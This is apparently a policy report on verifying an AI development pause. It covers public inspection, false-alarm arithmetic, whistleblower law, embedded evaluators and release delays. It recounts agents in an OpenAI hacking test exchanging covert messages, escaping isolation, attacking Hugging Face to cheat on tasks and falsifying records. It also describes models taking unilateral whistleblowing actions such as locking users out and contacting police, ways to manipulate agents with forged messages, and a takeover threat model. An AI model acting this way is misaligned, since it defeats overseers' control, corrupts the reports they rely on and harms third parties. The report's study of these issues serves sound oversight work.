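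AI analysts also make mistakes. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had to read more than a thousand very long records of AI agents at work. They delegated much of the reading to other AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". In its own test, Epoch AI found that leading models analysed data better than they interpreted results. This suggests a sensible division of labour in which AI lists suspicious sites and people decide what the evidence means.

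### Citizens as inspectors

Arms-control researchers proposed enlisting the public to detect violations long before AI could help. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested it in 1946, and in the late 1950s Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman called it "inspection by the people", according to WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*. It is now usually called societal verification, a term from Joseph Rotblat, a Manhattan Project physicist who later campaigned for disarmament.

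In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that technical inspection would never be reliable enough for a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons. For other weapons, detecting 90–95% of violations might be acceptable, but a country that hid even a few nuclear bombs could blackmail the rest. Rotblat wanted the treaty to require every member to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority.

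Rotblat's evidence that people would report violations was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. Clear majorities in all six favoured a duty to report, and at least half of respondents in each said they would report secret work on nuclear weapons. Across the survey, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would, compared with 69% of everyone else. But all six countries were democracies, and it is much easier to tell a pollster you would report your own government than to do it.

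*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023) recounts that governments negotiating the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered a reporting clause but did not agree to it. Instead, a network of universities and nonprofits grew up that studies satellite images and other public data. Some of its analysts were reacting to unfounded American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s. During an AI pause, independent analysts could similarly challenge a false accusation before governments acted on it.

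Most of these groups are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to watch countries that their own governments distrust. The 2023 workshop report calls this a "selective gaze". If the same happened with AI, a suspicious building in China would get far more attention than one in Texas, and Chinese officials would have some reason to treat the findings as partisan.

Rotblat thought citizens could easily spot nuclear violations because a weapons programme needs many specialists and complex facilities. A very large training run needs them too, but a 16-chip cluster does not. Rotblat also listed signs that scientists could watch for, such as colleagues who change jobs or stop publishing, unexplained recruitment, and bulk purchases of equipment. AI could search public records worldwide for these signs. They would be less informative than in nuclear physics, though, because AI companies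 already keep much of their research secret and often hire each other's staff.

### Why most alarms would be false

A search for hidden sites has the same false-alarm problem as the monitoring of chips, because real violations would probably be rare. Suppose analysts draw up a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, of which two really are breaking the pause. Their test flags 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. These figures are illustrative. The analysts can expect

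2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms and 998 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false ones.

A site the test flags has only a 1.8 ÷ 51.7 ≈ 3.5% chance of being a violation. The test also has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two violating sites, and it can't find any that aren't on the list.

Follow-up inspections would have to separate about two real violations from 50 innocent sites. For a government to be 90% sure of an accusation, a positive result would have to be about 250 times as likely at a real violation as at an innocent site. An inspection that caught 95% of the violations it examined would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent site in 260. More satellite pictures are unlikely to achieve this, because a building with unusual cooling will look unusual in every picture. Inspectors would need a different kind of evidence, such as the chips' records of what they had been computing.

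They would also need permission to visit about 50 places that had done nothing wrong. Some innocent owners would refuse in order to protect trade secrets, which would make refusal weak evidence of guilt. A pause agreement could reduce this problem by making such visits routine and specifying in advance what inspectors may see.

Rotblat warned that a government planning a violation might discredit a public reporting system by flooding it with false reports. AI has since made convincing false reports easy to write. If somebody submitted 10,000 and screening let 5% of them through, inspectors would have 500 more false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 300 would be real. Rotblat suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking who had sent the others, and punishing deliberate lies. But honest people also need anonymity, especially those living under harsh governments.

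### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, insiders and outsiders both had a chance to detect the same dangerous activity. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. They then used flaws in the store to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for help cheating on the test.

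A model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Observing the agents |
| 27 June | OpenAI security staff | Agents were probing the internal network | Internal alert |
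| 5 July | OpenAI security staff | Agents had taken control of the software store | Internal alert after an outage |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in | Its own security records |
| 16 July | The public | Unidentified AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents were OpenAI's | Comparing private records |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's announcement |

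OpenAI had warnings several weeks before anyone else but did not stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff decided on 27 June that the test could continue. After the July outage, staff fixed several flaws and restarted the tests within two days. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

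Hugging Face detected the attack without access to OpenAI's systems. It made the attack public three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, when OpenAI did not yet know it had caused the attack. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) points out that several security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time.

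Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

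Hugging Face might have identified the source eventually without OpenAI's help. It had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they were using, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. But even a week of uncertainty could be dangerous during an international pause. Schneier (2026) argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. A government that blamed the wrong country could cause such a crisis by mistake.

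Public AI was most useful after the attack, when an open-weight model helped Hugging Face reconstruct the agents' actions in hours instead of days. The analysis still took skill, because the agents had disguised their data. According to noze's account, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen passwords and keys, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the data.

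OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, according to Willison's timeline. On 21 July, the public learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a ban on training had been in force that summer, this disclosure would have exposed a violation within about six weeks, quick enough for most of the response windows in Gan's examples. But the disclosure happened only because the agents escaped and attacked a company that kept good records. A covert project that kept its models contained would have no victim to report it.

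Finding out why the agents did it took far more access than any member of the public has. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated, which a chatbot user could not have discovered.

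### The economic case for openness

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the lesson that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement that OpenAI (2026) published. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a more formal version of this argument. They write the total expertise available to check a model as

S(total) = S(firm) + Ω × S(public),

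where S(firm) is the developer's own expertise, S(public) is everybody else's, and Ω measures openness from 0 to 1. If a company had 100 people able to check its model and there were 1,000 outside, raising Ω from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the total from 200 to 600.

Catalini and colleagues expect openness to help because outside researchers can test a developer's safety claims, and people who use a model in many different settings find failures that its developer would never see. They accept that openness may also make the worst misuse worse. They call the net effect an empirical question, but expect the benefits to be larger because most users act in good faith.

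This argument is fairly convincing for ordinary flaws in public models, but it is weaker for a pause because Ω depends on the model. If a company trains a new model in secret, Ω is zero for that model even if everything else the company has made is open. The public can then help detect a violation only by finding the training site or seeing the model's effects, as Hugging Face did.

The good faith of most users is also less reassuring for a pause than for everyday safety. A million careful users can reduce the average harm from a public model, but they don't offset one covert project that uses the same model to break the pause.

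The formula also assumes that outside expertise is additive. Catalini and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems used to check other AI systems can share their blind spots. In the example of the 1,000 sites, if a second, equally accurate and fully independent test also flagged a site, the chance that it was a real violation would rise from 3.5% to about 39%. If the second test used the same AI model on the same images and made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 3.5%.

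Somebody also has to pay for the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies do too little verification because each bears the full cost of its own while everyone shares the benefits. Volunteers looking for secret data centres face the same problem. They also need satellite images from companies that vet their customers and often have governments as their largest buyers, and a government that wanted to protect a secret site could pressure those companies. Governments that wanted public scrutiny to support a pause would do better to fund several groups in different countries, using different data and methods, and to give them a formal way to request an inspection.

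## What can insiders report that the public cannot see?

A long pause would probably have to ban some research as well as limit chips. Outsiders can find a large data centre in satellite images, but they would have little chance of detecting banned research that way or by testing public models, because a better training method may exist only on a few machines and in a few people's heads. The researchers, their managers and the staff around them are the most likely to know about a breach.

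### Why research leaves little trace

In June 2026, Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, examined how governments could check compliance with a research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed in earlier sections, eight H100s can do that much computation in about 43 hours. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

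Research that needs large experiments is harder to hide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert project would want to test its ideas on big clusters, which inspectors would be monitoring. Scher suggests reviewing the code of every training run on those clusters for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A project could still invent a method in secret, but would struggle to use it on the world's largest clusters.

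Researchers are easier to count than ideas, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development. Most of them would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If 20,000 people had been doing the work, 10% of that effort would equal the work of 2,000 people.

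### Asking people what they know

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban. Eight are for covert projects, and whistleblowers come first among those eight. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering together would probably be the most effective way to find a covert project. Governments could set up reporting channels quickly and without intruding much on anyone.

Insiders may need a reason to take the risk of reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A government's own covert project would pay no penalty, so the rewards would have to come from a separate fund.

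Inspectors could also interview researchers routinely. The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets inspectors question staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but few people would reveal their government's secret project in front of one of its officials.

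Lie detectors would add little certainty. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff, though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers were breaking the ban, and a test caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 16 violators and 1,998 innocent people. Scher would use a positive result only as a reason to investigate further.

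An insider's tip also helps only if someone acts on it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded one. An AI treaty might have the same problem if governments feared the diplomatic damage from a mistaken accusation.

The main weakness of whistleblowing is that it depends on individual choices. If n people know about a violation and each has an independent chance q of reporting it in time, the chance that at least one does so is

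1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 200 people know about a covert project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear of retaliation halves each person's chance, this falls to 63%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%, or 10% with the same fear of retaliation. These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation overstates the chance of a report, because the project's leader would choose loyal people and tell most of them as little as possible.

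AI could greatly reduce the number of witnesses to a covert project. Such a project needs both experts and chips, but Scher writes that it would need only chips once AI can do the research itself. In July, Alex Cloud of Anthropic described no longer writing code and instead giving Claude high-level instructions to run experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at the company, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month. Both comments appear in akrolsmir's copy of a signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

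Insiders can also fail to understand what they see. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Different teams at OpenAI had each seen part of what happened. A covert project could deliberately separate its teams so that nobody knew enough to report.

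### Would the law protect someone who reported a breach?

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the employees. Breaking a pause might not be illegal either, since the pauses and delays of 2026 were company decisions that the companies could lawfully have reversed.

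| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Would it cover a breach of a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Only if the breach created such a danger or also broke SB 53 |
| New York's RAISE Act | It has no whistleblower section; the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and contractors | Under the labour law, a breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes, if the pause was law; otherwise only if the breach was dangerous enough |
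| EU AI Act, with the EU's Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Only if the breach also broke the AI Act, or the EU wrote the pause into law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Yes, if Congress had enacted the pause; otherwise only if the breach was dangerous enough |

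If a pause were not written into law, a whistleblower in the United States would often have to show that the activity they reported was dangerous. But a pause forbids many acts that are harmless in themselves, and one training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably hurt nobody. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who had seen one experiment that the pause forbids would find it hard to argue that it posed such a risk.

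SB 53 offers another route because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that wrote a pause into its framework would break state law by secretly resuming. The law also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Suppose Anthropic had begun pretraining its next model in December while still telling the public it was waiting until January. A safety employee could argue that the company had misled people about its risk management, though a court might see the delay as an ordinary business plan. The engineer who started the run might not count as a safety employee, and would then have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government.

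The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so a worker could report a company that trained such a model in secret. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists, independent evaluators or foreign inspectors. American trade-secrets law protects people who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to American officials or to a lawyer. An engineer who gave company code to a joint American and Chinese inspectorate could therefore have less protection than one who gave it to the attorney general, even if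 the inspectorate could make better use of it.

A pause treaty could fix much of this by requiring every member to protect people who make reasonable reports to the inspectorate, even if the reports turn out to be mistaken. Rotblat wanted a similar law in every country for nuclear weapons. This protection would help least when the covert project is the government's own. The work would probably be classified, and revealing it would be a crime in the same country whose courts the whistleblower needed for protection. In that case, the offer of asylum may protect the whistleblower better than any employment law.

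### What happened to people who spoke out in 2026

Three events in 2026 give some indication of what AI employees risk by speaking out, but none involved anyone reporting a breach of a pause.

The first was the open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. When akrolsmir copied the list that day, it had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them and OpenAI 330. Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

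Signing this letter carried little obvious risk, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it and both companies endorsed it. The number of names is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would report their own employer. Even with this support, almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. The list doesn't include their reasons, but some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid public attention.

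On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter by name, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

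Coxon's case shows that a researcher will sometimes give up a lot of money to warn the public, and that a warning from inside can reach an enormous audience. It shows less about what deters researchers from speaking, because Coxon still had shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, and an AI researcher can usually find another job. Others may have kept quiet because they had more to lose, and nobody can count them. Coxon's warning was about what competition might lead to. Although headlines called him a whistleblower, he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. After resigning, he could no longer report anything new from inside the company.

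OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October is more relevant to deterrence, but harder to interpret. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company gave no details of what any of the three had done.

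Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the day before. It described a different situation for each of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | He tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. He was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR |
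| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | He kept his managers informed, believed senior staff supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | Co-leader of the programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe) | She still had access to an executive's email because IT had failed to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

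All three denied leaking information about new model designs to the press. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public record doesn't settle who is right. If OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who follows the rules has less to fear than the headlines suggest. If the researchers are right, conduct that managers had accepted in September became a reason for dismissal in October. Other employees don't know which account is true, and that uncertainty could discourage a cautious person from speaking to an outside evaluator. The researchers feared this effect, but nobody has published evidence that OpenAI's staff now raise fewer concerns. The three dismissed researchers still published their criticism within about a week.

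Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company could formally comply with a pause and still weaken it by leaving employees to guess which conversations with outsiders are allowed. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Under a pause, that rule would be more useful if the government wrote it, since a company breaking the agreement would have no reason to make the rule permissive.

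### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, as his pacing plan proposed. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise to do the same.

Embedded evaluators reduce the dependence on whistleblowers, who have to come across a problem, recognise it and risk their careers to report it. An evaluator is paid to look for problems, has no company shares to lose, and can ask questions without revealing a suspicion. Evaluators can also talk to several teams. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the attack. An evaluator who had been there from May to July might have connected the agents' secret messages with the later break-ins, but only if both teams had mentioned what they saw.

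The company still has a lot of control under this arrangement, because it chooses the evaluators, decides what counts as employee-like access and can end the contract. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. Many employees also have no access to the most sensitive projects, so an evaluator with the same access as an employee could still miss a hidden team. For a pause, evaluators would also need records of what every chip had been doing and the right to report a suspected breach to the government without the company's approval. Removing the evaluators should trigger an inspection.

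Evaluators and employees depend on each other. Korbak's job was to help METR understand what had happened at OpenAI. If people in that position become afraid to talk, evaluators may keep their access to documents but lose the people who know which documents matter. In return, evaluators can give employees someone inside the building to talk to who is neither their manager nor a journalist.

### Could AI models report violations themselves?

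If AI takes over more of the research, models will have access to the code, the experiments and many of the messages that human witnesses used to see. In some tests, models have reported apparent wrongdoing without being asked.

In the *Claude Opus 4* system card (a report on the model's testing), published in May 2025, Anthropic described how the model acted when testers gave it a command line, showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and told it to take initiative. Anthropic wrote that the model "frequently" took bold action, which included locking users out of systems and contacting the police and the press. In one scenario, it discovered faked drug trials and emailed regulators.

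In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour more systematically by placing models from several companies in a range of staged cases of misconduct and recording whether they contacted outsiders. The rates varied widely between model families. Models reported much more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complicated or when they had a detailed workflow and more tools. A company doing forbidden research would give its models complicated tasks and detailed workflows, and would be unlikely to encourage them to act morally, so its models would probably be less likely to report it.

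The tests also produced false reports. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to play the users and colleagues of another. Its developers tried 111 scenarios on 14 models. Some of the models attempted to report plainly harmless acts, such as a company dumping clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. These models seem to have reacted to how much a scenario resembled a scandal, without checking whether anyone was being harmed.

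Even rare mistakes would overwhelm inspectors with false reports. Suppose, for illustration, that public models handle 10 million AI programming tasks a day and wrongly report one in 10,000, producing 1,000 false reports daily. If a covert project sends 100 tasks a day and the models recognise 10% of them, inspectors will also receive ten true reports, about 1% of the total. The true reports might stand out if all ten concerned the same customer, but a careful project would spread its work over many accounts.

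People could also manipulate the models. A rival could provoke an accusation against an innocent company by planting forged messages where the company's AI agents would find them. A guilty company could give its models a false explanation, for instance that the inspectors had approved an experiment. A model usually can't check such claims outside the conversation. It may also suspect that the situation is a test, and it would often be right.

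Privacy is another objection. People give AI models medical records, legal papers and half-formed ideas. If a model might send these to the authorities on its own judgement, some users would stop trusting hosted models and move to open-weight ones, where nobody can watch for violations. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Its reasons are that the model's judgement isn't good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no system for handling such reports.

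An authorised system would avoid some of these problems. Scher proposes that AI should screen all code at high-risk organisations and tell inspectors only about possible violations. Everyone would know about the monitoring, and a person would check each alert. Inspectors would still have to verify that the company ran the review on all its code, that nobody had tricked the reviewing model, and that the model was not sabotaging the work. Scher also notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

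Neither version would do much about a covert project with its own chips. The project's leaders could download an open-weight model, train it not to report them, and disconnect it from the internet. But they would lose the help of the best hosted models, which might slow them by some months. For now, slowing covert projects seems a more realistic benefit of AI monitoring than catching them.

### Does public access make insiders more believable?

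Supporters of public access can argue that insiders are easier to believe when listeners can try the technology themselves. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the *Right to Warn* letter accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. Readers had to decide largely on trust whether to believe the letter. Coxon said in 2026 that models detect when someone is testing them, and outside researchers can look for that behaviour in public models. A programmer who uses Claude at work has some basis for judging whether Cloud's description of Claude running experiments is plausible.

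Public access to a model can make an insider's claim more plausible, but it isn't evidence of a violation. Suppose an engineer says that a company secretly trained a stronger model last month. Using the public model may convince a listener that stronger models are possible and worth worrying about. For evidence that the company trained one, the listener would still need chip records, internal messages or a second witness.

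Experience with public models can make people less likely to believe an honest insider. Someone who has just seen a model make a simple mistake in a tax return may doubt that AI threatens humanity. If the company's internal models are much better, that person is judging the warning by the wrong product, and the comparison becomes more misleading as the gap between internal and public models widens. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised a related concern when he signed the July letter, warning that rules for public models alone could push the most advanced capabilities beyond independent scrutiny.

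The attention Coxon received doesn't show whether using AI models makes people more likely to believe insiders' warnings. His warning came less than two months after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, and he had given up money to make it. Either fact could have made people take him seriously, whether or not they had ever used Claude. To isolate the effect of using a model, researchers could ask a random half of a group to spend an hour with a current one, show everyone the same insider's warning, and compare how many in each half believed it. They could then repeat the test with an accusation that a company had broken a pause. Public access would probably affect belief in the general warning more than belief in the accusation, which inspectors would want documents to support anyway.

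## Does delaying public release slow development or hide it?

Three times between April and July 2026, the public had to wait for a frontier model that its developer already had. Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These restrictions limited who could use a finished model but didn't stop anyone from training the next one.

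| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Legal basis | None needed | Export-control law | None; the request was formally voluntary |
| Period | 24 February (first internal use) to 9 June (public release of a similar model) | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| Length | 105 days | 19 days | 13 days |
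| Who could still use it | Anthropic's staff and, from April, selected partners | Under the order, Anthropic staff who were US citizens or lawful residents | OpenAI's staff and about 20 companies |

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company described the model in a 244-page document, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members were to repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, says the members include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

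Anthropic's staff were using the model at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The paper warns that rules written for public release may miss the risks of internal use. Anthropic continued developing models too. In April its previous best model was Claude Opus 4.6, and by June it had also released Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

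Many programmers doubted Anthropic's explanation. In comments collected by InfoQ (2026), some suggested that the model might cost too much to run or that the secrecy was marketing, and some recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced and then held back on safety grounds. They could not test their suspicions without access to the model. Competitors were not far behind, though, and OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, a model with similar hacking ability, in the same month.

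Anthropic ended the withholding on 9 June by releasing one new model in two forms. Fable 5, available to everyone, had strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough.

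### The government withdraws Fable

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

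Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters journalist Freifeld. A report from Amazon prompted the letter. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the withdrawal kept very little from foreign intelligence services.

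The legal basis for such a broad order was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither clearly covers a person who types a question and gets an answer. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce itself had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

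Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts the government's best available reply, which is that giving customers access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because they can distil the model from its answers. The rules on releases to foreigners within the United States exempt finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from them to the source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

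The government's motive was harder to judge because of its relations with Anthropic. Mills noted that the company was already on a Pentagon blacklist, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported speculation that officials were singling it out. A government that enforced a pause through private letters would face the same suspicion every time.

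On 26 June, after two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for how serious a bypass is, since neither companies nor officials had one when the Amazon report arrived.

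The order did affect Anthropic's internal work, because some employees could not lawfully use the company's best model for two weeks. That was a by-product of how export law treats foreigners. The order did not limit training, and American staff could still have used the model to help build its successor.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick relaxed the order against Anthropic. About 20 companies could use it at first, and the government had approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed to the restrictions because this seemed the quickest route to a general release, but it objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

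No law required OpenAI to comply with the request. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation on new models and ruled out compulsory licensing. When Mills reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted". But the government had just removed a competitor's product from the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The smallest version later became the default in free ChatGPT accounts.

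During those 13 days, the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were already active inside OpenAI. The delay to GPT-5.6 did not cause the attack and could not have prevented it, because officials and trusted partners were checking GPT-5.6, not the separate unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

### Why a release delay could make things worse

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from AI Futures Notes, the AI Futures Project's blog for less polished work, appeared while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Its author's worry is an AI takeover, either by an AI with goals that nobody intended or by one that serves a few people. The argument has four steps:

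1. A company finishes a model and uses it internally for AI research before the public can use it.
2. That model helps to build a stronger successor and so influences the successor's goals.
3. The company releases the successor. If it is both able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.
4. The disaster therefore happens after a public release, but its cause lies in the earlier internal use.

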